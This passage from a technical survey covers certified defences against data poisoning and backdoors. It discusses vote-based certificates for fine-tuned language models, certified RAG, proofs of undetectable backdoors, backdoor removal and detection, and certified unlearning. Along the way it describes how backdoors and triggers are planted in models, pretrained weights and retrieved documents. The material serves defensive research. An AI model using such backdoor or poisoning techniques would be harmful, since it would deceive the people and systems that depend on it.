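The first token matters because some attacks work by replacing the start of a refusal, such as "Sorry", with "Sure". But even with the run-off and only one changed example, the proof covers an average of eight tokens, fewer than in a typical sentence.

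Validity certificates extend further into the answer. Ghitu and Wicker used the unsafe answers in the dataset as the harmful outputs and assumed, in the attacker's favor, that the model had already written the beginning of each one. These figures apply only to the exact wording of those answers, so an attacker might still get the same advice in different words.

A budget of 9 is close to the limit for 20 models, and the plain vote can certify it only when all 20 agree. Gemma2-2B agreed much less often, and its plain vote certified only 9.60% of first tokens at that budget. The run-off certified 42.41%, which is also more than the 26.19% that Targeted Partition Aggregation proved safe from the harmful token. A token that cannot change cannot become harmful either, so at large budgets the run-off may be the better choice even for validity. (The comparison is approximate because the stability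 tests used slightly more random sampling.)

Ghitu and Wicker report much better results for the collective validity certificate. At a budget of 9, it protected the first token on 99.00% of prompts for OLMo-1B, 95.50% for Gemma2-2B and 92.59% for Qwen1.5-4B.

These figures are probably too high. At a budget of 7, 34.37% of the Gemma2-2B prompts had no individual certificate, so an attacker controlling seven well-chosen models could make the harmful token at least tie for the lead. Checking the possible vote counts shows that, on any such prompt, more than half of all possible sets of nine models would make that token win outright. At least one set of nine must therefore work on more than half of these prompts, or about 17% of the total. That leaves at most 83% protected, well below the reported 95.50%. The program printed in the paper has one condition reversed, so the attacker can exploit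 only models that already vote for the harmful token. If the code contains the same mistake, that could explain the discrepancy.

### The vote against an actual attack

Ghitu and Wicker also tested the 20-model vote against an existing backdoor attack. They altered about 10% of the preference data so that the preferred answers mentioned one of four targets: immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. They measured the attack's success by how much more often the model mentioned the target than a model trained on clean data did.

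The vote reduced attack success in every setting tested. The success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.73% for OLMo-1B and Tesla, and from 40.5% to 2.90% for Qwen1.5-4B and immigration. Gemma2-2B was hard to attack even without the vote, with success rates between 1.33% and 13.3%.

No certificate covers this attack, because it changed far more than the nine examples that a vote among 20 models can tolerate. The result resembles Wang and Feizi's finding that voting on images often stops more poison than the proof guarantees. But each of the 20 language models received only 250 training updates, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so part of the improvement may come from less training. The attack was also not designed to defeat a vote.

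### The shared pretrained model

Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All 500 models in the tool-calling test started from the same pretrained network, and each was fine-tuned on only 100 examples. If that network contained a backdoor, a trigger could make nearly all the models call the same wrong tool. The vote would be almost unanimous, so the wrong call would get a valid certificate with a radius close to 250.

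An attacker could plant such a backdoor by editing the network's weights before releasing it, or by poisoning the pretraining data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list surviving later fine-tuning as one of attackers' usual goals. They also tested defences built for one stage of a model's development against attacks from another, and the defences rarely worked. However, they found that some weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models had less effect on the newer ones they tested.

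Voting could protect against poisoned pretraining data only if the defender also pretrained each model separately on its own part of that data. Each model would then learn from much less text and would probably be far less capable. Otherwise, the defender has to trust the supplier of the pretrained model or remove any backdoor from it before tuning.

Under these certificates, a prompt with a trigger also counts as a separate prompt. A radius for one prompt does not cover the same prompt with "What do you think?" added, which needs its own certificate. As with the stickered stop sign, even that certificate does not help if the added text would also mislead a cleanly tuned model.

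### Text classifiers that tolerate triggers

For the simpler task of classifying text, researchers have proved guarantees that also cover the trigger. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides the words, instead of the training examples, among the models. A hash function assigns every word in the vocabulary to one of $m$ groups, and each model receives only the words in its group, both in training and when it classifies a new text.

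If the trigger is the made-up word "cf", only one model receives it, whether the attacker puts it in ten training texts or ten thousand. A trigger of $e$ different words can affect at most $e$ models. The radius is still half the winner's lead, but it is now measured in trigger words instead of poisoned examples. If seven models vote 6 to 1, for example, no trigger of one or two words can change the label. The defender also sorts the words in each group into a fixed order, so an attacker gains nothing by rearranging a sentence.

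Pei and colleagues compared this method with Levine and Feizi's vote and with bagging. The table shows certified accuracy against a one-word trigger on three tasks.

| Method | Share of training texts poisoned | Sentiment | Offensive language | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi's vote | 1% | 0% | 12.40% | 0% |
| Bagging | 1% | 0% | 5.23% | 0% |
| TextGuard | 1% | 39.04% | 62.32% | 75.89% |
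| TextGuard | 10% | 36.18% | 60.06% | 74.98% |

The guarantee weakens quickly as triggers get longer. On offensive language with seven models and no false labels, certified accuracy was 64.17% for one trigger word, 40.02% for two and 15.30% for three. These figures come from certifying all test texts together, which takes into account that a trigger affects the same models on every text. Certifying each text separately lowered the two-word figure to 33.25%.

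As in Weber and colleagues' proof for images, the comparison dataset lacks the trigger but keeps the attacker's false labels. These labels alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Without a trigger, accuracy on offensive language fell from 76.09% when 10% of the training texts were mislabelled to 38.97% when 30% were.

Splitting up the words also destroys context. "Not" and "bad" may go to different models, and then neither can recognise "not bad" as praise. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method less suitable for tasks such as answering questions. They also built a version that shows each model the whole test text and splits up only suspicious words in training. It was more accurate and stopped many actual attacks, but the proof does not cover it. An attack that rewrote sentences into a particular grammatical form still succeeded 18% to 44% of the time in the main comparison,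 and up to 61% of the time when the attacker poisoned more of the training texts. The method assumes that the attacker can poison only the training texts, so the pretrained model behind all the classifiers again has to be clean.

Randomized smoothing is another way to certify language models. The noise that Weber and colleagues add to pixels has no direct equivalent for words, so fuzzed randomized smoothing makes random edits to the text and adds noise to the model's parameters. It measures a trigger by the number of single-character edits needed to insert it, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces a character or swaps two neighbouring ones. The method first searches for the parts of the text where the model seems most vulnerable, then concentrates its edits there. The defender does not need the poisoned training data. Sun, Sen and Ruan (2024), in *CROWD*, also use smoothed classifiers to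 certify language models against backdoors. Both methods protect a classifier's label, not generated text.

### Corrupted documents at answer time

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, so attackers can manipulate the answers without touching the training data. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) certifies answers against planted documents, again by separation and voting. The model answers the question separately from each small group of documents, and the defender counts the keywords in the answers. If nine answers name Everest as the highest mountain and one planted page leads to Fuji, "Fuji" appears too rarely to influence the final answer. On a set of questions about recent news, the method answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. When an attacker controlled one of ten documents,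 the method provably kept 38% correct. Ordinary retrieval offers no such guarantee.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) proposes another provably robust way of combining retrieved documents. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead filters out documents that affect a separate language model differently from the majority. It proves that the filter removes every planted document if planted documents are a minority and differ enough from the legitimate ones in that model's internal activity. The defender can't confirm the second condition for a new question without already knowing which documents are planted. Xiang and colleagues' proof requires only a limit on the number of planted documents.

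## Proofs that a backdoor has been removed from a finished model

The certificates for training data all assume that the defender controls at least the last stage of training. A customer who buys or downloads a finished model controls none of the training, so any proof about that model has to start from something the supplier cannot influence.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy on its own records. But the company may have hidden a mechanism that approves any application after a tiny change, such as different final digits in the requested amount. The company could then sell these changes to applicants.

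The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it overrides the model's normal answer if the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves as before on them.

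This signature-based backdoor works with any classifier. A defender with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and read the answers, cannot tell the backdoored model from the original, because finding an input on which they differ would mean forging a signature. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the defender make new ones. But a defender with white-box access, who can read the parameters, might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

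Goldwasser and colleagues also proved the stronger result that even a defender who has the parameters and the training data cannot efficiently detect the backdoor. This result covers only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. One applies cosines to its features (a method called random Fourier features), and the other uses ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them. Detecting the pattern in the cosine network would require solving lattice problems that underlie much of modern cryptography. The ReLU result relies on a different conjecture, that finding a hidden cluster in a random graph is computationally hard.

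Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine construction using only standard numerical tools in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. However, the construction may give the attacker little extra power, because Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's.

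A customer could ask the supplier for a cryptographic proof that training followed the agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, and it would cost the supplier much more than training alone. It wouldn't help a customer who relies on the supplier to design the procedure.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent never changes it. A customer would probably notice that training had no effect, but the researchers also found that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive gradient descent.

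### Removal without detection

Goldwasser and Shafer compare removing a backdoor to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. They base their methods on an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ (so results wrap around at $n$), but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and makes three calls to the program:

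$$(x + u) + (y - u) = x + y.$$

For 27 + 58 modulo 100 with $u = 40$, the program calculates 27 + 40 = 67, then 58 − 40 = 18, and then 67 + 18 = 85. The user never asks for 27 + 58 directly, so it doesn't matter if the program gets that sum wrong.

Each call fails about 15% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the three fails is at most about 45%, and the result is right at least about 55% of the time. The user repeats the calculation with new values of $u$ and takes the most common answer. After 1,000 repetitions, the chance that this answer is wrong is below 1%.

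A problem is random self-reducible if the answer for any input can be worked out from the answers for random inputs. The addition example is not yet secure against an attacker, because it assumes that the errors are scattered at random. If $n$ is 1,000, an attacker could spoil every sum that starts with 7 by changing only 0.1% of the possible sums. The first call for 7 + $y$ would then always fail. A secure method needs each call, on its own, to look like a random draw from all the inputs, so that the attacker cannot predict which input it will use.

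### What secure backdoor mitigation guarantees

Secure backdoor mitigation, as Goldwasser and Shafer define it, starts with a suspect model $f$ that the procedure can query but does not need to inspect. The procedure may also use labelled examples that the attacker has not touched. It makes random choices, so it could produce many different models from the same $f$. Let $G_f$ be the distribution of these models, and let $G^*$ be a distribution of accurate, clean models that depends on the task but not on $f$. The procedure is secure if

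$$d_{\text{TV}}(G_f, G^*) \le \mu(s) \quad \text{for every } f \text{ with error at most } \varepsilon_0.$$

Here $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, and $\mu(s)$ shrinks extremely quickly as the defender raises a security setting $s$, for example by repeating more steps. The output must also have an error of at most $\varepsilon_1$.

The definition makes no assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor or whether it has a trigger. It covers a tax model that secretly clears certain people as well as one that responds to a hidden pattern. After secure mitigation, the attacker's choice of model has almost no effect on the result. The clean model can still make mistakes, including on an input with a sticker, but the attacker did not choose them.

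The suspect model must be accurate, but an inaccurate one would not be worth cleaning anyway. The defender can check accuracy on fresh labelled examples, and 1,000 are enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points.

The guarantee also requires the true labels to follow a known kind of pattern, such as a nearly linear relationship. Defenders can sometimes test this but usually have to assume it. The attacker does not control the true labels, but the guarantee does not apply if the assumption is wrong.

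The procedure must also be cheaper than training a new model. Otherwise, the defender could simply throw the suspect model away and start again.

### Rebuilding the whole model

Global mitigation produces a complete clean model. Goldwasser and Shafer prove that this is possible for tasks with yes-or-no inputs (+1 or −1) when every combination of inputs is equally likely and the labels are close to what they call a Fourier-heavy function.

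Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which is the product of some of the inputs. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2x_3.$$

A function is Fourier-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least some threshold $\tau$ in size. In this example, $\tau$ is 0.5.

Suppose a form has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the correct label is the majority answer to three of them. The supplier's model gets this right, except when a secret pattern appears in the other 97 answers. An accurate model differs from the true function on only a few inputs, which limits how far its weight on each parity can be from the true weight. If the model is accurate enough for the theorem, the size of its weight is still at least 0.33 on each of the four parities in the true function, and at most 0.17 on every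 other parity. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can then find those four by querying the model, without checking all $2^{100}$ parities.

The defender keeps only this list of parities and re-estimates their weights from fresh labelled examples. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list, with or without a backdoor, so the attacker has almost no influence on the new model.

For yes-or-no labels, the theorem requires an error rate of at most $(\tau/12)^2$, which is about 0.17% in this example. The result also covers shallow decision trees, which classify through a short series of questions. With 128 inputs and trees up to seven questions deep, $\tau$ is 1/64, so the model can make at most about one error in 590,000. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million labelled examples, even if the model gets all of them right.

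Mitigation can still save a lot of computation. When the depth grows logarithmically with the number of inputs $n$, the procedure takes polynomial time. The standard method for learning such functions from random examples takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ time, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists.

### Cleaning one answer at a time

Local mitigation produces a clean answer for one input instead of a clean model. For tasks where the true labels are close to a linear function, Goldwasser and Shafer query the suspect model at two random points on a line through the input, then extrapolate from those two outputs to get the answer at the input.

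Suppose the true labels are $2x + 1$ and the defender wants the label at $x = 0$, which should be 1. The attacker may have set the model's answer there to 50, so the defender instead queries the model at 0.8 and 0.9, where the true labels are 2.6 and 2.8. The model's answers are off by +0.01 and −0.01, so it returns 2.61 and 2.79. The line through these two points has slope 1.8, which gives a label at 0 of 2.61 − 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.17.

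This is much better than 50, but errors of 0.01 have grown to 0.17. The two points are only 0.1 apart and the target is much further away, so small errors in the answers change the line's slope considerably.

The problem gets worse with more dimensions. For example, the defender might want the label at the centre of an $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1, with inputs spread evenly through it. The share of inputs within distance $r$ of the centre is then $r^n$, so in 100 dimensions half of them are more than 0.993 from the centre. Two typical points on a line might be at distances 0.986 and 0.997, and the same errors of +0.01 and −0.01 would then change the extrapolated label by about 1.8.

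The defender could avoid this by choosing points further apart, but an attacker could then predict where the queries would fall. The procedure instead picks one random input and then a second on the same line, chosen so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. An attacker who corrupts few inputs will therefore rarely affect a query. The defender draws many pairs, discards those that are too close together, and takes the median result. If at most 1% of the model's answers are badly wrong, at most 32% of the remaining pairs can contain a bad value, which is too few to corrupt the median.

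The number of queries does not depend on the dimension $n$, and the procedure needs no labelled examples except those used to check the model. But to guarantee an answer within $\delta$ of the clean one, the model must be within $\delta/(20n)$ of the true label on at least 99% of inputs. With 100 dimensions, an answer within 0.1 requires a model accurate to within 0.00005 on at least 99% of inputs. The attacker can still choose the answer within that margin of 0.1.

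An improved version estimates any systematic bias by comparing the model with fresh labelled examples, then subtracts it. It assumes that the noise in the true labels is random and not malicious. The errors then grow by a factor of about $n^{9/10}$ instead of $n$, ignoring constants, and the attacker can no longer shift the average answer.

For a polynomial of degree $d$, the defender queries $d + 1$ points on each line and fits a curve through them. The errors can grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$, ignoring constants. For a quadratic function in 100 dimensions, the factor is about 160,000. Goldwasser and Shafer show that, for a closely related problem, growth by a factor of roughly $n^d$ is unavoidable.

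### Where removal cannot work

Randomized smoothing, a seemingly simpler method that takes a vote among the model's answers near an input, can fail to clean a single answer because an attacker who supplies the model can corrupt all the answers nearby. In the 100-dimensional ball, changing every answer within 0.5 of the centre affects only $2^{-100}$ of the inputs, far too few for an accuracy test to detect. If the noisy copies of an input all stay within that distance of the centre, the vote returns the attacker's answer.

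Goldwasser and colleagues proved that smoothing can prevent a small trigger from changing an answer much, provided the noise is much larger than the trigger. An attacker who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger, and adding more noise to counter this makes the model less accurate.

No removal method can use fewer resources than retraining for every possible task. Even if the supplier is honest and the model is perfect, the defender doesn't know this and still has to build a clean model, with the supplied model's answers as extra information. Goldwasser and Shafer cite a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman showing that, for a method that has to work with every distribution of inputs, such answers save almost no resources compared with learning from random labelled examples alone.

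Knowing the distribution of the inputs is not enough either. If a separate coin toss decided each input's true label, the defender could learn nothing about one input's label from the labels of others. The methods for linear functions and polynomials work because the true labels of different inputs are related.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a different problem, in which the defender has to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. They describe it as a game:

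1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function from a known class.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

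The defender can read the function's full description but has no trusted labelled examples. Goldwasser and Shafer make nearly the opposite assumptions: the task comes from nature, the attacker can target any input, and the defender needs only the model's outputs.

The random trigger is essential to the game. If the attacker could choose everything after seeing the trigger, the "original" function could have an exception at that input and the "backdoored" one could have a similar exception elsewhere. The defender could not tell them apart.

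With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning approaches 100% if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one divided by the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. Suppose the VC dimension is 100, and the attacker uses 100 such inputs with equal probability. Changing one label affects 1% of inputs, and the changed function looks as normal as the original.

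If the backdoor affects only one input in 100,000, the defender can do much better. To check a given input, the defender draws 20,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the given input's label. About 82% of these sets contain no altered inputs, so predictions based on them usually match the original function. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the suspect function's label. This resembles Levine and Feizi's vote, but the defender takes the training data from the finished function.

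The prediction method behind this theorem can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than a single prediction. The defender counts how many questions the tree asks before it answers, and rejects the input if there are too many. This works because the tree must ask many questions to single out the trigger of a backdoor that affects almost no other inputs. Random inputs rarely need that many. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, at most 0.1% of them need 20 or more questions.

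Christiano and colleagues prove that, if obfuscation is secure, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing against every program of manageable size. Obfuscation is a cryptographic technique that rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Neural networks can carry out the same computations as programs of this size, so under the same assumption no efficient defence can work for all networks. But the result does not show that ordinary training produces networks that are this hard to defend.

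An attacker who can only poison the training data has fewer options. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the model can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of the poisoned examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

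Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule began to succeed together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. The defender still has to obtain examples of triggered inputs, which may be difficult, and learning the trigger rule does not by itself remove the backdoor.

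### Certified detection

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) inspects a finished image classifier without changing it. The method is guaranteed to raise an alarm if the classifier contains a backdoor that meets certain conditions. The attacker may control the whole training process, and the defender has only a small set of clean images.

The method adds noise to images and checks whether the model gives one label unusually often. The defender takes one image from each class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of each, and records the share of each image's copies that receive each label. The defender then averages each label's share over the images. Xiang and colleagues call the largest average the local dominant probability.

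Suppose there are four classes. If a clean model gives every noisy copy the label of its original image, each label has an average share of 25%. Now suppose a backdoor makes the model label images as class 4 when they contain a faint trigger. The triggered version of each image is very close to the original, so some noisy copies may also get label 4. If this happens to 40% of the copies from the other three classes, label 4's average share rises to 55%.

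To decide what counts as unusually high, the defender trains up to 100 small-scale clean models on the available images and compares their scores with the suspect model's. Let $s$ be the score that triggers an alarm, $\sigma$ the noise level, and $\Delta$ the largest change the trigger makes to any of the chosen images. Let $\pi$ be the share of noisy copies of a triggered image that get the attacker's label, taking the image with the lowest share. An alarm is guaranteed if

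$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Phi^{-1}(s)\right).$$

The proof uses the same Neyman–Pearson argument as Weber and colleagues' smoothing method. With a noise level of 1, an alarm score of 0.4 and a trigger that works on 90% of noisy copies, the guarantee covers triggers with a norm below about 1.5. It does not cover the 4-by-4 patch from the earlier example, which has a norm of 4.

The guarantee is strongest against faint triggers that still work in noisy images. But the defender doesn't know the trigger, so they cannot check whether it meets this condition. If there is no alarm, the model may still contain a backdoor with a larger or less reliable trigger.

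Xiang and colleagues tested the method on traffic signs (GTSRB), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of attacks with guaranteed detection, then the share actually detected. The random patterns had a norm of at most 0.75, and their row shows the best results across the settings tried.

| Trigger | GTSRB | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint random pattern | 98% / 100% | 84% / 100% | 98% / 98% |
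| Chessboard pattern | 85% / 95% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Blended pattern | 35% / 95% | 80% / 90% | 40% / 60% |
| BadNets patch | 15% / 90% | 65% / 95% | 25% / 75% |

On TinyImageNet, a harder benchmark, the guarantee covered 40% of the random patterns, and the method detected 72%. The guarantee cannot cover WaNet, an attack whose subtle triggers differ from image to image. Xiang and colleagues found that a simple vote over noisy copies of the input often stopped WaNet, but they did not prove it would. They also excluded models with several triggers or target labels.

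The method also needs a limit on false alarms, because a detector that always raised an alarm would catch every backdoor. Xiang and colleagues prove such a limit on the assumption that the defender's clean models tend to score higher than properly trained clean models, which was true in their experiments. To catch more attacks, they ignored the highest 20% of the scores from the defender's clean models when setting the threshold. With many such models, this allows a false-alarm rate of up to about 24%. In the tests with the last three triggers in the table, the method raised no false alarms on GTSRB or SVHN but flagged 25% of clean CIFAR-10 models.

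### Modern neural networks

No proof of backdoor removal covers a modern neural network. Goldwasser and Shafer's procedures can query any kind of model, but their guarantees apply only when the true labels follow one of the simple patterns described above and the inputs are evenly distributed. Photographs and text do not meet these conditions. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work for real models.

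Later research on undetectable attacks has moved closer to realistic networks. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor in networks with many layers so well that even a detector with unlimited computing power would do little better than guessing. Their proof requires that the first layer compress the input with fixed random weights, that the later layers roughly preserve distances, and that the inputs be whole numbers. Unusually, the backdoor lets the attacker change an input substantially while the network's output stays almost the same.

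Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, planted backdoors in two widely used kinds of image classifier, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer. They conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable but do not prove it. None of the five standard defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) proves undetectability for pretrained image classifiers, but Eggen and colleagues point out that the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has random noise in its weights, which is not what a customer would normally expect to receive.

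The linear case shows that a backdoor may be removable even if nobody can detect it. A similar proof for photographs or text would need a known relationship between the true labels of different inputs, so that a defender could infer the true label of one input from the model's answers to others.

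## Certified unlearning and what it guarantees about poisoned data

A developer who finds poisoned examples in the training data can delete them and retrain the model, which the buyer of a finished model cannot do. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for updates that need less and provably produce almost the same model. Most of this work was motivated by privacy law, which lets people ask a company to erase their data, but the same methods can remove the effect of poisoned examples.

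### The guarantee and its reference model

The examples to delete form the forget set, and the remaining ones form the retain set. Training and unlearning both involve random choices, so each could produce many different models. Certified unlearning compares the unlearned model, $U$, with a reference model, $R$, whose training never used the forget set. The guarantee holds with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

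$$P(U \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(R \in S) + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P(R \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(U \in S) + \delta.$$

For example, $S$ could contain every model that labels a particular stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. If both parameters are zero, the unlearned and reference models have the same distribution.

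Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, use the most obvious reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set. They explain that the two models need more than similar parameters, because in some linear models a particular weight is nonzero only if a particular example was in the training data. Even if that weight were shrunk almost to zero, it would still reveal that the example had been there.

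*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) and *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) use a different reference model, which is retrained on the retain set and then put through the unlearning procedure with an empty forget set. This model contains the same random noise as the unlearned one, so the guarantee can hold even if the noise has made both useless.

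### When the forget set misses some of the poison

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is negligible, so the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 2.72. If the forget set contains all the poison and a retrained model would still respond to the trigger by chance with a probability of 1%, the unlearned model responds to it with a probability of at most about 2.7%.

Suppose the developer misses some of the poison, and a model retrained on the retain set obeys the trigger with 95% probability. The retrained model ignores the trigger with 5% probability, so the certificate limits the unlearned model's probability of ignoring it to at most 13.6%. The unlearned model therefore obeys with at least 86% probability, which means the certificate guarantees that the backdoor survives. The same calculation applies to the average attack success rate over many triggered inputs.

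A stricter guarantee makes this worse. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the trigger would work on the unlearned model at least 94% of the time. Even perfect retraining has this problem, because it lies in the reference model. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) found that retraining from scratch without the identified poison repaired only 40.68% of the damage, because the new model learned the trigger again from the missed examples. Corrective unlearning, which starts from an incomplete list of the poison, therefore needs a target other than the retrained model.

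### Retraining one part at a time

Retraining from scratch on the retain set meets the guarantee with both parameters at zero. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) reduces the computation this takes with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). As in Levine and Feizi's vote, the developer trains a separate model on each part of the data, called a shard, and combines the models' answers. Deleting an example therefore requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it.

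Cutting each shard into slices saves more time. If a shard has five slices, the developer trains on the first and saves the parameters, then adds the other slices one at a time, saving after each. To delete an example in the fourth slice, the developer goes back to the parameters saved after the third and repeats only the last two stages. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) explains that sharding works for any kind of model, while slicing requires one that learns incrementally.

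Splitting the data can again reduce accuracy. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), accuracy holds up on simple tasks, but harder ones need techniques such as transfer learning, which starts from a network trained on another task. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that the savings shrink when deletions affect many shards at once. Cleaning up after an attack is likely to affect many shards, since 50 poisoned examples scattered at random across 20 shards land in about 18 of them on average.

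*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that methods of this kind are exact as long as people choose what to delete without using the published models. Someone who studied the models could choose deletions that depend on how the developer randomly divided the data, and the remaining shards would no longer look like a fresh random split. A developer can prevent this by assigning examples with a hash function and fixing the random seeds, as Levine and Feizi do, so that the remaining data alone determines the models.

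With that setup, the votes also protect against poison the developer missed. Suppose the developer deletes the known poison and retrains the affected models. If a label then has a certified radius of 9, up to nine missed insertions cannot have changed it.

### A Newton step hidden by noise

Guo and colleagues update the existing model instead of retraining any of it. Their method applies to linear models trained with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights, which together give the training objective a single lowest point. After a deletion, the old parameters are no longer at the lowest point for the remaining data. The method then takes a Newton step, which estimates the new lowest point from the objective's slope and curvature at the old parameters.

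Suppose a model predicts a single number, its training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction is the average, 4. After the developer deletes the 10, the slope of the remaining loss at 4 is 2 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 12, and the curvature is 2 × 3 = 6. The Newton step lowers the prediction by 12/6 = 2, from 4 to 2, which is the average of the remaining numbers.

The result is exact because the curvature of squared error is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, a common linear classifier, the curvature varies, so the step lands slightly off the lowest point of the loss. The remaining error could reveal something about the deleted example, so Guo and colleagues hide it by adding a random slope to the loss before training. A model that is slightly off the lowest point for one random slope is exactly at the lowest point for a slightly different one. If the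 slopes vary enough, nobody can reliably tell an imperfect deletion from exact retraining.

The errors add up over repeated deletions. If the random slope has standard deviation $\sigma$, their total must stay below

$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}}.$$

With $\sigma$ at 10, $\varepsilon$ at 1 and $\delta$ at 0.0001, the limit is about 2.3. The developer calculates an upper bound on the error from each deletion and retrains from scratch when the sum of these bounds would exceed the limit. The bounds are far above the true errors, so the developer retrains more often than necessary.

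Guo and colleagues deleted training data from a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s in 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for retraining. They also trained a linear classifier on one million photographs of scenes, using features from a network already trained on public images. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, and the developer could then make more than 10,000 deletions before having to retrain. The certificate covers only the linear classifier, not the network that supplies the features.

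Poison may be harder to delete than ordinary data. The digits that required the largest updates had odd shapes, because unusual examples affect the model more, and effective poison may also have a large effect. The worst-case error bound also grows roughly with the square of the number of examples deleted in one step. Deleting 100 examples at once can therefore cause about 10,000 times the error of deleting one, while deleting them one at a time can cause only 100 times the error.

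*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) compares one Newton step with two when the model has many parameters. Basaran and colleagues consider a developer who no longer has the original training data. They estimate the curvature from a substitute dataset instead, and add more noise the more its distribution differs from that of the original data. Their proof requires knowing that difference exactly, but a developer would normally have to estimate it. The developer also still needs the examples in the forget set.

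### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

These proofs do not apply to neural networks because their loss can have many low points. Koloskova and colleagues avoid the problem with a method whose proof makes no assumptions about the loss. The developer first clips the model's parameters, scaling them down if their norm exceeds $C_0$. Each step then computes a gradient on the retain set, clips its norm to $C_1$, updates the parameters and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter. After enough noisy steps, ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set repairs the model.

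The proof compares a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from a model retrained without the forget set. After the first clipping, the two are at most $2C_0$ apart. With a learning rate of $\gamma$, each update can add at most $2\gamma C_1$ to the distance, while the noise makes the two runs harder to tell apart. In the simplest version, $T$ steps are enough if the noise in each step has variance

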